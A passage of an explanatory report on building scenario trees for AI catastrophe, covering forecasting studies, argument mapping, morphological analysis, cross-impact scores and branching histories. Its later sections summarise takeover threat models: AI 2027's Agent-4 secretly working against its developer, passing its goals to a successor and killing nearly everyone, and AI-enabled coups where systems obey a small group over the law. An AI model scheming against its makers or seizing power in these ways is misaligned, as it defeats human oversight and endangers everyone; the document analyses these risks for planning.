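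| By 2030, experts think a pathogen that could threaten extinction is possible and will be cheap to make | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2030, AI does much of companies' purchasing | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Popular question: by mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.28% | Not asked |
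| Popular question: AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions with later dates, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Both ratios are based on the opinions of eight people, or seven for most of the popular questions.

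One of the eight people raised the average from about 0.5% to 3.55%. This person gave the administrative warning shot a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which scores 25% of the maximum. Without that answer, the interview questions due by 2030 would still be ahead, by a factor of six or seven on the published averages.

The selection of questions is a more serious problem. Most of the rated interview questions had done well in a screening, where the same eight superforecasters gave one-minute answers, whereas most of the popular questions were chosen only for their popularity. McCaslin and colleagues also included two questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the screening. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, and the first beat hardly any of the popular questions. The study therefore supports interviews followed by screening,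 but provides little evidence in favor of unscreened interview questions. The experts also didn't share the superforecasters' low opinion of popular questions, and found the popular question about matching human intelligence more informative than the question about power-seeking.

No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, so a larger study might rank the questions differently. The table is still a good source of candidate nodes.

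Each estimate also needs a recorded reason. The experts would nearly double their estimate of the probability of extinction after an administrative warning shot. A reader of the study asked why, since a scare might also push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied by pointing to the tiny sample and the particular kind of warning shot. It added that the worried group in its adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, said escalating disasters would lower their estimate, mostly because society would respond. An event can be evidence that AI is dangerous and can also lead to better precautions. The study let participants count either effect, so a government can't infer from it that preventing the event would reduce the risk. An interviewer can find out which effects a participant counted by asking what they think would happen after the event.

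### How the nearer-term questions have turned out

There is no track record yet, because nearly all of the first-tier questions run to 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again then, to see whether they change their minds by as much as they said they would. One question is dated 2026 and resolves yes if two of three things have happened, such as AI systems alone writing three academic reviews in well-regarded journals and three apps in commercial use.

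The institute posted its most informative questions on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024, but the odds there reflect only what a few visitors expect. The power-seeking question, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, stood at 70% on Metaculus in October 2024, with 12 forecasters, and at 66% on Manifold in May 2025. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34% in March 2025.

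Manifold's conditional odds fail the benefits manager's test. In May 2026, the odds of extinction in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which seems to have had two traders, were 34% if the administrative warning shot happened and 8% if it didn't. Combined with the 34% chance of the event, they imply a 17% risk of extinction. For the power-seeking question, the odds were 45% and 13%, which combined with the 66% chance of that event imply a 34% risk. The odds date from different months, but that seems unlikely to fully explain a doubling of the risk.

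Some wording may also make the questions hard to resolve. The power-seeking question is whether developers tried to "disable or destroy" a system that cost at least $5 million. It is unclear whether stopping one training run but keeping the model would count.

### Premises recovered from texts

When stakeholders won't give an interview but have published their views, argument mapping can recover their premises from the text. In the sentence "Companies are racing, so they will probably release systems they don't understand, unless regulators step in," the conclusion is that companies will release systems they don't understand. The race is a reason for it, possible intervention by regulators is a reason against it, and "probably" is a rough statement of confidence. The mapper also has to supply the unstated premise that it takes longer to understand a system than to build one, and the map should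 mark this premise as the mapper's addition.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned arguments about AI into networks of linked claims by hand. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about its automated successor, AMTAIR, estimates that this took 200 to 400 hours of expert time per model. AMTAIR gives the text to a language model, which first writes out the claims in ArgDown, a plain-text notation that indents each supporting or opposing claim beneath the one it bears on. The model then adds probabilities in BayesDown, an extension of ArgDown that other software can read as a network.

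AMTAIR also changes what the indentation means, from "supports" to "causes". This is risky, because a reason to believe something is often not a cause of it. A survey in which most researchers expect an accident supports the claim that one will happen, but doesn't cause it. If the model draws the survey as a cause, the tree will wrongly imply that cancelling the survey would make an accident less likely.

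The thesis's main test case is a report by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith had already split his argument into six premises and given each a probability, so a successful extraction would be little evidence that the method works on an essay that does neither. The chapter's examples also contain numerical errors. The six probabilities it lists for Carlsmith multiply to 6.4%, but it gives the overall probability as about 5%. Its BayesDown example gives catastrophe a 5% probability, disempowerment 20%, and catastrophe given disempowerment 95%, but the last two imply that the probability of catastrophe is at least 19%.

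Arithmetic can't show whether the writer holds the extracted premises. To test that, two people could map the same text independently and compare their maps with the model's. The writer could then strike out any premises they don't recognise as their own. Until someone has done this for a range of texts, it makes sense to treat an extracted map as a draft to discuss in an interview.

### What the MTAIR team learned about asking

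The MTAIR team had built a large model and wanted experts to correct it, but concluded that asking for probabilities would be premature because people may mean different things by the same term. Researchers disagree, for instance, about what counts as a "mesa-optimiser", roughly a trained system that has developed goals of its own. If someone asks them whether mesa-optimisers will emerge, their answers won't all be about the same claim. People who aren't already worried about mesa-optimisers may also be unable to answer at all, which would bias the sample towards those who are.

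The team borrowed pile sorting from anthropology. The participant gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, talking as she works. She can duplicate a card that belongs in two groups or write a new one for a missing term. The interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other people would agree. When the team described the method in 2021, they had tried it only among themselves, and the only way they had found to summarise the results was through long qualitative discussion.

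They also noticed that a hesitant answer can reveal a missing node. For example, an expert may say that the speed of hardware progress depends on whether AI has accelerated the economy by then. It is better to add the economy to the tree and ask for an estimate in each case than to average the two cases into one number.

### Who gets asked

The conditional-trees study tried to cover all four combinations of views but didn't succeed. The institute found its experts through its funders, its own networks and their recommendations. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The institute included the three superforecasters to add people who thought the risk was low. As a result, almost everyone who doubted the danger was a professional forecaster, while the people who feared it were almost all specialists, so the study can't separate the effect of opinion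 from that of training. The format also excluded some experts, because interviewers couldn't always turn an interview into questions when the participant wouldn't keep to the structure. The interviewers report that most such participants were older professors.

The questions are narrow in other ways too. Several measure the decline of society by charitable giving in the United States, corruption in the US or EU, or well-being in Europe. Because every interview was about extinction, the study collected few premises about how a small group might entrench its power.

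None of the participants took part as a person whom AI systems might lock out of a bank account or a polling station. A benefits claimant may know which appeals nobody reads, and an election official may know how long a count could continue by hand. An AI researcher is unlikely to know either fact, and both are relevant to whether people could take authority back from a machine.

The study offers evidence against letting a well-informed colleague speak for an absent group. Five people who had worked closely with the worried experts stood in for them at the screening stage. For questions due by 2030, the stand-ins' ratings were strongly negatively correlated with those the experts later gave. The experts ranked second a question that had been in the bottom half at screening. The sample was small, but if close colleagues can predict a group's ratings this badly, a research team in London or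 San Francisco should not expect to guess the premises of a nurse in Lagos.

Popular forecasting questions scored poorly, but nobody had interviewed the people who wrote them or asked those people for signs of extinction risk, so the scores don't show that the public has little to add. A fair test would give members of affected groups the same hour-long interview, question writers and screening as the experts, then compare the scores.

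The interview may need changes for people who don't usually work with probabilities. They can describe how things would go wrong in a place they know, and give chances as "so many times out of a hundred" only at the end. Forecasters can separately estimate probabilities for the resulting questions. The builder should keep both sets of numbers, because a large gap between the estimates of people who know a system from inside and those of people with good forecasting records may itself be a crux.

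### Leading questions, vague nodes and invented premises

A leading question such as "Would you describe the companies as reckless?" suggests a premise to the participant, whereas "How would you describe the companies?" lets her supply her own. McCaslin and colleagues advise interviewers to leave silences unfilled and to explain the method with an example from an unrelated subject. To detect leading questions afterwards, someone who wasn't present can go through the recording and mark who first mentioned each premise. The tree should leave out any premise the interviewer mentioned first, unless the participant later argued for it unprompted.

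The task can also steer participants' answers. By default, the study's interviewers asked for events that would raise the risk, and they asked for events that would lower it mainly when someone's estimate was already very high. Asking every participant for one event of each kind would add only a few minutes.

To check whether a node like "AI gets out of control by 2035" is too vague, the builder can write three borderline cases and ask two people separately whether each counts. If their answers differ, the wording needs work. A precise question can also mislead if it would resolve yes in very different worlds. The study's question about 2070 resolves yes if no AI system is both generally capable and aligned. On average, the experts thought a yes would make extinction 1.5 times as likely, while the superforecasters thought it would make extinction 0.8 times as likely. The superforecasters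 may have reasoned that such a world probably has no generally capable AI at all. Asking each participant to describe the most likely way for the question to resolve yes would have shown whether they did.

Invented premises are harder to catch, since the participant usually believes in them. Someone who has held a conclusion for years may, when asked, give good reasons that had nothing to do with how she reached it. The interviewer can test a premise by asking her to imagine that it is false. The benefits manager said that her 10% would fall to 5% if no auditor reported such dependence. The interviewer might later ask her to imagine that every benefits office in the world can run on paper for a month. If she stays at 10% and answers that the real danger was always the armed forces, then her conclusion was not based on dependence.

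One such answer isn't proof, because a person may have several independent reasons, each nearly sufficient on its own. The interviewer should therefore also ask her to suppose that all the premises she has listed are false. If her estimate is still 8%, it rests mostly on something she hasn't yet said.

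## Choosing uncertainties and combining them into scenarios

Twenty interviews can produce a hundred premises, which is too many for one tree. The builder has to pick a few parameters, which are uncertain features of the world whose values distinguish one scenario from another. The pace of AI progress is one parameter, and its values could be "plateau", "steady" and "fast". At this stage, a scenario is a combination of one value for each parameter, such as fast progress, control by one state and no international agreement.

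### Which uncertainties to keep

A parameter is worth including if its value would greatly affect the endpoint and nobody can confidently predict it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) calls such factors critical uncertainties and uses six: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Important facts that are nearly certain belong on the sheet of starting conditions. Uncertain factors with little effect on the endpoint, such as which company will have the most popular chatbot in 2030, can be left out.

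The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, added a second filter for its 2025 scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, then kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It dropped "upstream" parameters, which matter mainly through their effect on another parameter, such as public backlash against AI, which makes an agreement more likely. It also dropped "downstream" parameters, which mostly follow from the rest, such as mass job loss, which depends on how well AI systems can work by themselves.

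The filter saves work, but a tree builder should keep a list of what it removes, since an upstream driver is often the event at which two scenarios diverge. The Centre dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan from its parameters, yet an invasion of Taiwan is the turning point in one of its finished scenarios. It also dropped "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence with AI, reasoning that superintelligent AI would probably bring it anyway. But whether one state gains that advantage may be the most important node in a tree about entrenched power.

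### From four combinations to fifteen million

The simplest way to combine parameters is a two-by-two grid, which crosses two extremes of one parameter with two extremes of another. Wack's early trial in France had this form. Crossing slow or fast progress with concentrated or dispersed control gives four scenarios that are easy to remember, but the grid has no room for a third parameter, such as an international agreement.

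Allowing more values per parameter gives a larger grid. Convergence Analysis combines three dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposed by the economist Korinek, with the three levels of difficulty that the AI company Anthropic considers for making AI safe, giving nine scenarios. Combining the parameters helps because the preferred date can depend on the difficulty. Someone who looks only at dates might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five. If making AI safe turns out to be easy, the same person might prefer five years, because the benefits would come sooner.

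The number of combinations is the product of the number of values each parameter can take, so it grows quickly as parameters are added. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for working through combinations by hand at four to six parameters, and cites Hua and Belfield's paper on EU competition law as an example at that limit. Four of the paper's parameters have three values and the fifth has six, which makes 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield instead assessed the law against each parameter separately, which made the work manageable but hid any effects of parameters interacting.

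Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and The Question of Control*, went much further. Four of their 14 parameters have four values and ten have three, so the number of combinations is 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544. (The paper counts 47 values in total, but its table lists 46, which is the number that fits the product.)

Fifteen million scenarios are too many to read, but analysts can check every pair of values because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of scenarios. Johansen makes this point in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, using a table he built for Norwegian defence planning.

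| Set | Values of each parameter | Combinations | Pairs of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hua and Belfield | 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 486 | 126 |
| Centre for Future Generations | nine with 2 | 512 | 144 |
| Johansen | 4, 4, 8, 6 | 768 | 176 |
| Kilian and colleagues | four with 4, ten with 3 | 15,116,544 | 981 |

### Morphological analysis, step by step

General morphological analysis makes use of this difference. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised the method in the twentieth century for problems that are hard to solve by calculation.

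1. State the question and the date to which the answers apply.
2. List each parameter's values. Together they must cover every possibility, and no two may overlap. Johansen fixes the two extremes first and then fills in the middle.
3. Take each pair of values from different parameters and ask whether both could be true at once. A pair can fail on logic, because the definitions contradict each other, or on evidence, because the world makes it impossible or very unlikely.
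4. Delete every combination that contains a failed pair.
5. Group the survivors that are alike for the purpose at hand, and give each group a name.

Johansen says the third and fourth steps often remove more than 90% of the combinations. His table had parameters for the actor, its goal, its method and its means. The pairwise check reduced 768 combinations to 12, and he grouped these into six classes of threat, from strategic attack down to foreign military exercises in peacetime.

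Checking values in pairs can miss some contradictions, because three values may be compatible two at a time and still be impossible together. It's worth reading through the remaining combinations once to look for these. *Morphological prospection* (Voros, 2009) draws on psychological research suggesting that people assess possible futures better if they have to examine them in detail before deciding. This supports being systematic, but a good checklist might work as well as a table.

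### An example with 18 combinations

Suppose a builder has three parameters: the pace of progress (plateau, steady or fast), control of the leading systems (one state, a few companies or many developers), and whether there is a binding agreement to slow development (yes or no). These give 18 combinations (3 × 3 × 2) and 21 pairs of values from different parameters.

She rules out two pairs. She reasons that fast progress can't coexist with the agreement, because the agreement exists to prevent it, and that control by one state can't coexist with a plateau, because rivals would catch up once the leader stopped improving. Ruling out the first pair removes three combinations, one for each kind of control. Ruling out the second removes two, one with the agreement and one without. No combination contains both pairs, so 13 remain.

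| Pace and agreement | One state | A few companies | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau, agreement | Out | In | In |
| Plateau, no agreement | Out | In | In |
| Steady, agreement | In | In | In |
| Steady, no agreement | In | In | In |
| Fast, agreement | Out | Out | Out |
| Fast, no agreement | In | In | In |

She can then sort the 13 combinations into four groups. "Stall" contains the four in which progress plateaus, and "managed progress" contains the three that pair steady progress with the agreement. "National project" contains the two in which one state is in control without an agreement, at either a steady or a fast pace. "Open race" contains the remaining four, in which companies or many developers compete without an agreement. The right grouping depends on what the tree is for. "Open race" mixes steady and fast progress, for example, which would be a mistake if the builder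 mainly wanted to know how much warning governments get.

### How one exclusion can hide a catastrophe

The builder's first exclusion is logically necessary only if "agreement" means one that everybody obeys. Governments sometimes sign agreements and break them. Suppose the leading states all agree to slow down, but one continues in secret. Because its rivals have slowed down, its lead grows every month, and inspectors find out only when it no longer needs to hide. This scenario combines fast progress, control by one state and a binding agreement. It is one of the three combinations she deleted, and it is a fairly direct route to entrenched power.

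Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the agreement has a 30% chance of being signed, a signatory cheats in this way in 10% of those cases, and half of those cheats lead to entrenched power. The path then has a probability of 1.5%. If the remaining paths to entrenched power have a combined probability of 3%, deleting this one hides a third of the total risk. It also makes the agreement look safer than it is, because every remaining scenario with an agreement has slow or steady progress.

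The second exclusion is also doubtful, because a plateau could start from systems much better than today's. Even at the bottom of the Government Office for Science's capability scale, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than in 2026. A state that took over its national AI companies after progress stalled might have all the surveillance it needed to stay in power.

Two judgements had a similar effect in the Norwegian exercise. Johansen's group concluded that no state could take military control of the whole of Norway, since only Russia might have a motive and it lacked the capacity. They also held that overthrowing the government would require full control of the territory. Together, these judgements removed every scenario of regime change, leaving an attack to extract political concessions as the worst case. The first may well have been sound, but the second is easier to dispute because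 an attacker might replace a government by seizing the capital. Johansen recommends testing how different judgements change the result, and mentions an alternative method that grades each pair's consistency on a five-point scale instead of passing or failing it.

The builder of a catastrophe tree should record whether she excluded each combination on grounds of logic, evidence or convenience. After grouping the remaining combinations, she can return, one at a time, to those she excluded for evidence or convenience and look for a path from each to an endpoint. If she finds one, she restores the combination to the tree as an unlikely branch.

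### Kilian and colleagues' survey

Kilian and colleagues asked people at universities, AI companies, risk organisations and online forums to rate each value for likelihood and for impact, where higher impact meant greater danger. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. On a scale of 0 to 100, respondents gave the highest average impact ratings to a fast takeoff (88), an arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). Of all the values, they rated the US or Europe developing advanced AI first as the most likely (78).

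These ratings can't be used as branch probabilities in a tree. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving within 20 years at 42, in 20 to 40 years at 66, and after more than 40 years at 43. Only one of the three can happen, yet the figures add up to 151 because respondents rated each separately. The ratings also predate ChatGPT.

To turn the ratings into scenarios, the team averaged the scores of the two values in each pair and used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points into as many clusters as the user chooses. They wrote a narrative for each of the four resulting scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Convergence Analysis objects that the scenarios can be no better as predictions than the expert opinions they are based on.

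Averaging can also give similar ratings to incompatible pairs of conditions. Widely dispersed AI paired with misuse as the main risk averages 55.5 for both impact and likelihood. The combination of AI held by a single group and AI built with a mixture of current and new techniques averages 58.5 for impact and 55 for likelihood. An algorithm that works on these averages would place the two pairs close together, although AI cannot be both widely dispersed and held by a single group. Similar ratings are therefore weak evidence that two conditions belong in the same scenario.

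The questions were also a problem. In a comment under *AI Alternative Futures*, the call for participants, the researcher running the survey called it "rather ambiguous" and said he had learnt a lot about what not to do.

The data may be more useful for choosing parameters than for building scenarios. The impact of race dynamics ranges from 13 for cooperation to 86 for an arms race, so respondents thought the value of this parameter mattered greatly. For the dominant type of risk, the range is only 58 to 71. Someone building scenarios who had to shorten the list of parameters could reasonably cut the dominant type of risk first.

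### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations relied on discussion where Kilian and colleagues used an algorithm. It gave each of its nine parameters a yes-or-no definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times as fast. It then discarded combinations that it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explained four of these exclusions:

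- No automated AI research and no reliable method of alignment, because misalignment would matter less if AI stayed relatively weak.
- An arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because AI would then be unlikely to become a high enough priority for national security.
- A developer at least a year ahead of all others, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement.
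- Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. The Centre did not think this unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy. (The code printed beside this rule gives the opposite combination, apparently by mistake.)

Anyone concerned with catastrophe has reason to re-examine the first and third. The first leaves little room for scenarios where people lose control of weaker AI, which Chin and colleagues consider possible. The third makes sense if the leading developer is American. But taken literally, it also discards the case where a Chinese developer is a year ahead, because the American lead is then also "less than a year".

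The four rules cut the 512 combinations to 210. The Centre then narrowed these to about ten by discussing which worlds policymakers most needed to see and which differences changed the story. Most of the selection therefore relied on judgement, and the Centre doesn't claim that others could replicate the method. Twenty outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, then commented on the drafts. For instance, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but added a second ending after reviewers suggested that rivals might settle into a long stand-off.

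The result was five scenarios with two endings each. For the largest training run, the last column gives the yearly growth the Centre assumed at the outset, before physical limits begin to slow that growth.

| Scenario | Main development | Endings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI agents stay poor at long research tasks | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem, with a wave of cyberattacks | 2.5× |
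| Big AI | Progress is steady and moderate | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail, in which a few companies dominate | 3× |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause, in which competition revives | 3.25× |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete through state-backed projects | Hot War, after an invasion of Taiwan; Multipolar World | 3.25× |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control, in which AI systems try to consolidate power | 3.5× |

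The Centre and the Government Office for Science both decided against giving likelihoods, but the Office picked its scenarios by a vote. For its first set, in 2023, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing the inconsistent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Such a vote can leave out an unlikely catastrophe simply because another scenario covers more topics.

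Neither set can serve as the branches of a tree as published. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios overlap and that the world could move from one to another. Anyone who borrows a published set should redefine the scenarios to be mutually exclusive and add a branch for all other outcomes.

### Cross-impact balances

Morphological analysis covers only whether two values can coexist. To capture how strongly each value promotes or hinders another, analysts can use cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart introduced in 2006. They score each influence, usually from −3 to +3, and they score the two directions separately because the strengths can differ. For example, one state's control may speed up progress more than fast progress helps one state take control.

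The table below gives invented scores for the three parameters in the earlier example. Each row shows how one value influences the others.

| Influence of | Plateau | Steady | Fast | One state | A few companies | Many developers | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | – | – | – | −2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Steady | – | – | – | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | – | – | – | +2 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
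| One state | −2 | 0 | +2 | – | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| A few companies | −1 | +1 | 0 | – | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Many developers | +1 | 0 | −1 | – | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Agreement | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | – | – |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

To test a combination, the analyst takes the rows for its values and adds up each column. The combination is consistent if, for every parameter, its value has the highest total or ties for it. For example, the combination of fast progress, control by one state and an agreement is consistent, even though the morphological table excluded it. The rows for "one state" and "agreement" give plateau −1, steady 0 and fast +1, so fast is highest. The rows for "fast" and "agreement" give one state +3, a few companies 0 and many developers −3, so one state is highest. The rows for "fast" and "one state" give agreement +2 and no agreement −2,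 so agreement is highest.

The reason is the score of +1 from "one state" to "agreement", which is based on the assumption that a leading state would like to bind everyone else. The agreement slows progress less than the state's resources speed it up. The only other combinations that pass are steady progress under a few companies and a plateau with many developers, both without an agreement.

The result depends heavily on the scores. If another analyst thinks a leading state would refuse to sign, and changes its influence score from +1 to −2 for the agreement and from −1 to +2 for no agreement, the consistent version of the first scenario has no agreement. Two people who disagree about the scenario can therefore trace their disagreement to one cell and argue about that cell.

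This precision takes more work because every pair needs two scores. The example requires 42 scores, and Kilian and colleagues' parameters would require 1,962. The correlations that Kilian and colleagues calculated between their parameters' ratings can't replace these scores, because a correlation can't show which parameter influences the other. The method also favours combinations whose parts reinforce one another, so it may reject unstable states that the world passes through on the way to a worse one.

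### End states without a history

Both methods describe where the world might end up but not the events that lead there. Johansen calls his scenarios static points and considers this an advantage, because planners who reason from cause to effect tend to miss rare events such as wars.

The missing events matter because a combination of just three parameters can come about in six different orders. In one history, the major powers sign an agreement, then one state breaks it to take the lead. In another, a state takes the lead first and forces the agreement on everyone else. Both end with fast progress, one state in control and an agreement in force, so they occupy the same cell of the table. But better inspections might have prevented the first history and would have come too late for the second.

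A table also gives each parameter a single value for the whole period, so it can't show ten years of steady progress followed by a sudden acceleration. The Centre for Future Generations dealt with this by drafting the selected combinations year by year by hand, using the same opening for scenarios that began alike until some event separated them. The writers, not the table, supplied these events, which became the branching points. Finding such events requires methods that produce sequences.

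## Ordering events into branching histories

Fast progress, control by one state and a binding agreement together describe an end state. To turn it into a path, the builder has to say which events produced it, in what order, and who could have stopped them.

### Questions to ask of each event

Working backwards from the end state shows what must be true before each event. The builder then reads the chain forwards and asks who acts at each event, what they want, what they know, and what else they might have decided. The table does this for State A, the state in the earlier example that secretly breaks the agreement.

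| Event | Who acts, and why | What they know | What must already be true | A different decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading states agree to slow down | Governments, to stop rivals getting ahead | Where the largest data centres are | Inspectors can count the chips in them | One state refuses to sign |
| State A runs a secret site | A's leaders, who expect others to cheat | Where inspectors look | A has chips that nobody has registered | The leaders decide that exposure would cost too much |
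| An engineer finds out and keeps quiet | The engineer, to protect her family | That the site exists, but not how far ahead it is | A can punish informers | She tells the inspectors |
| AI takes over most research at the site | A's leaders, to finish before anyone finds out | That rivals have slowed down | The systems can do the work | The leaders stop to test whether the systems obey |
| A disables its rivals' armed forces | A's leaders, to end the threat of retaliation | The size of their lead, which rivals discover too late | The systems obey, and rivals can't strike back | A reveals its lead and bargains |

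Even then, the path only covers the seizure of power. It must also include whatever would keep A's rulers in control after the founders die.

This story depends on the knowledge column, which is easy to skip. A's rivals do nothing for several steps, which makes sense only if they don't know about the site. If they learned of it early, they would have good reason to restart their own programmes, and the path would turn into an arms race.

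A branch is worth drawing at a decision if the person might really have chosen otherwise, given what they knew, and if the other choice would change the endpoint or its probability. The engineer's silence meets both conditions, but most decisions don't. For example, A's leaders could have put the site in a different province, but the rest of the story would be the same.

### How *AI 2027* came together

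AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a much longer history of this kind. It covers the period through the end of 2026 in five parts, then goes month by month from January to October 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company.

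The team wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story depends on some of its supporting forecasts more than others. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the team made the forecast of computing power early and copied its figures into the text. They also listed hypotheses about what goals an AI system might have, and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came later. By then, moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team used these forecasts partly to space out the milestones but mostly to explain dates it had already chosen. These later forecasts are therefore not independent support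 for the dates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the writers, note that the story shows roughly their most likely date for artificial general intelligence, and that their median was somewhat later. Choosing the most likely event at every step also leaves out shocks that are unlikely in any given month. Lifland gave the example of a shock with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest event will never include it, but the chance of at least one such shock over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such shocks.

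### One vote, two endings

AI 2027 branches only once, in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to carry on or slow down. The evidence that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind.

If OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its own goals. Governments and companies gradually hand control to AI, which kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer kind of system, which turns out to do what people want, although nobody had time to make sure.

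The team first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending to show how people might stay in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the slowdown harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad position. According to Lifland, the team also tried to write an ending in which solving the problem took longer than a few months, but couldn't find realistic geopolitical assumptions that allowed such a long pause. This failed attempt is useful evidence for someone building a scenario tree, though it may partly reflect what the team knew about diplomacy. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes only the race ending as realistic and criticizes the slowdown for its "wildly optimistic miracles".

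Both endings of *AI 2027* belong among this tree's catastrophes if Rodriguez and Cox are right about them. Introducing a programme about the same team's later *AI 2040*, they describe the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Readers who see the endings side by side may assume that they are equally likely, or that one is good and the other bad.

The story also passes through other points where it could have branched:

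| Date in the story | What happens | Branch left out |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | The President decides not to nationalise OpenBrain | The government takes over the company |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | The theft fails, and the American lead stays longer |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain's systems stop reasoning in readable English | Researchers can still read the reasoning and spot bad intentions |
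| August 2027 | China's approaches about arms control lead nowhere | Talks are under way before the October vote |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the safety team's warning | The public never hears of it |

If each of these events had a 70% chance (an invented figure) of going as it does in the story, given the ones before it, the chance of reaching the vote by this route would be about 17%. The two endings would then leave out histories with a combined probability of about 83%. AI Futures Project acknowledges that readable reasoning would make the story considerably more optimistic, and invites readers to write their own branches.

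### Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

In *AI 2027*, a hostile AI system causes the catastrophe. Two other accounts from 2025 don't require a hostile AI. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because the economy, culture and government come to work without them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises and criticises the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

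| Account | Causal steps | Step that carries most of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI automates AI research; the systems acquire goals that nobody intended; the committee overrides the warnings; Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its goals; people hand over the economy and the armed forces; AI kills them | Agent-4 gives its successor the goals it wants, although its own makers had failed to do the same with Agent-4 |
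| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces workers, then managers; people cease to matter to the economy; AI-made content changes the culture; governments run on AI and stop needing citizens to take part; institutions drift away from human interests | People see their influence fading but can't win it back |
| AI-enabled coup | A small group controls the most capable AI; the systems obey the group rather than the law; AI does the work of soldiers and officials; the group takes over the government and removes every way of ousting it | AI replaces the people whose refusal would have stopped the coup |

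A general can't occupy a capital alone, so coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Forethought points out that AI systems could do the soldiers' work without refusing. Leaders might openly build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust, or a small group might keep the most powerful systems for itself.

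Each account therefore suggests a different branch point. In a coup, the branch depends on who sets the instructions of military AI systems and whether those systems refuse illegal orders. These factors hardly affect gradual disempowerment, which can happen even if every system obeys the law. In that case, the branch depends on whether citizens or governments take back some authority while institutions still depend on them.

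### Resistance and uneven adoption

Jedlička's main objection is that nobody in the gradual accounts fights back. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says the only feedback in either account makes matters worse.

He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also expects adoption to differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions have little in common. People might even react so strongly to the expectation of superhuman AI that they prevent it, a possibility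 he calls a "social singularity".

The paper he criticises already contains part of a reply, since by his own account Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolt. His examples also give them some support, because he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. As for uneven adoption, holdouts might give in because, in Lifland's account of the race ending, a country that kept people in charge would fall behind its rivals and lose to them.

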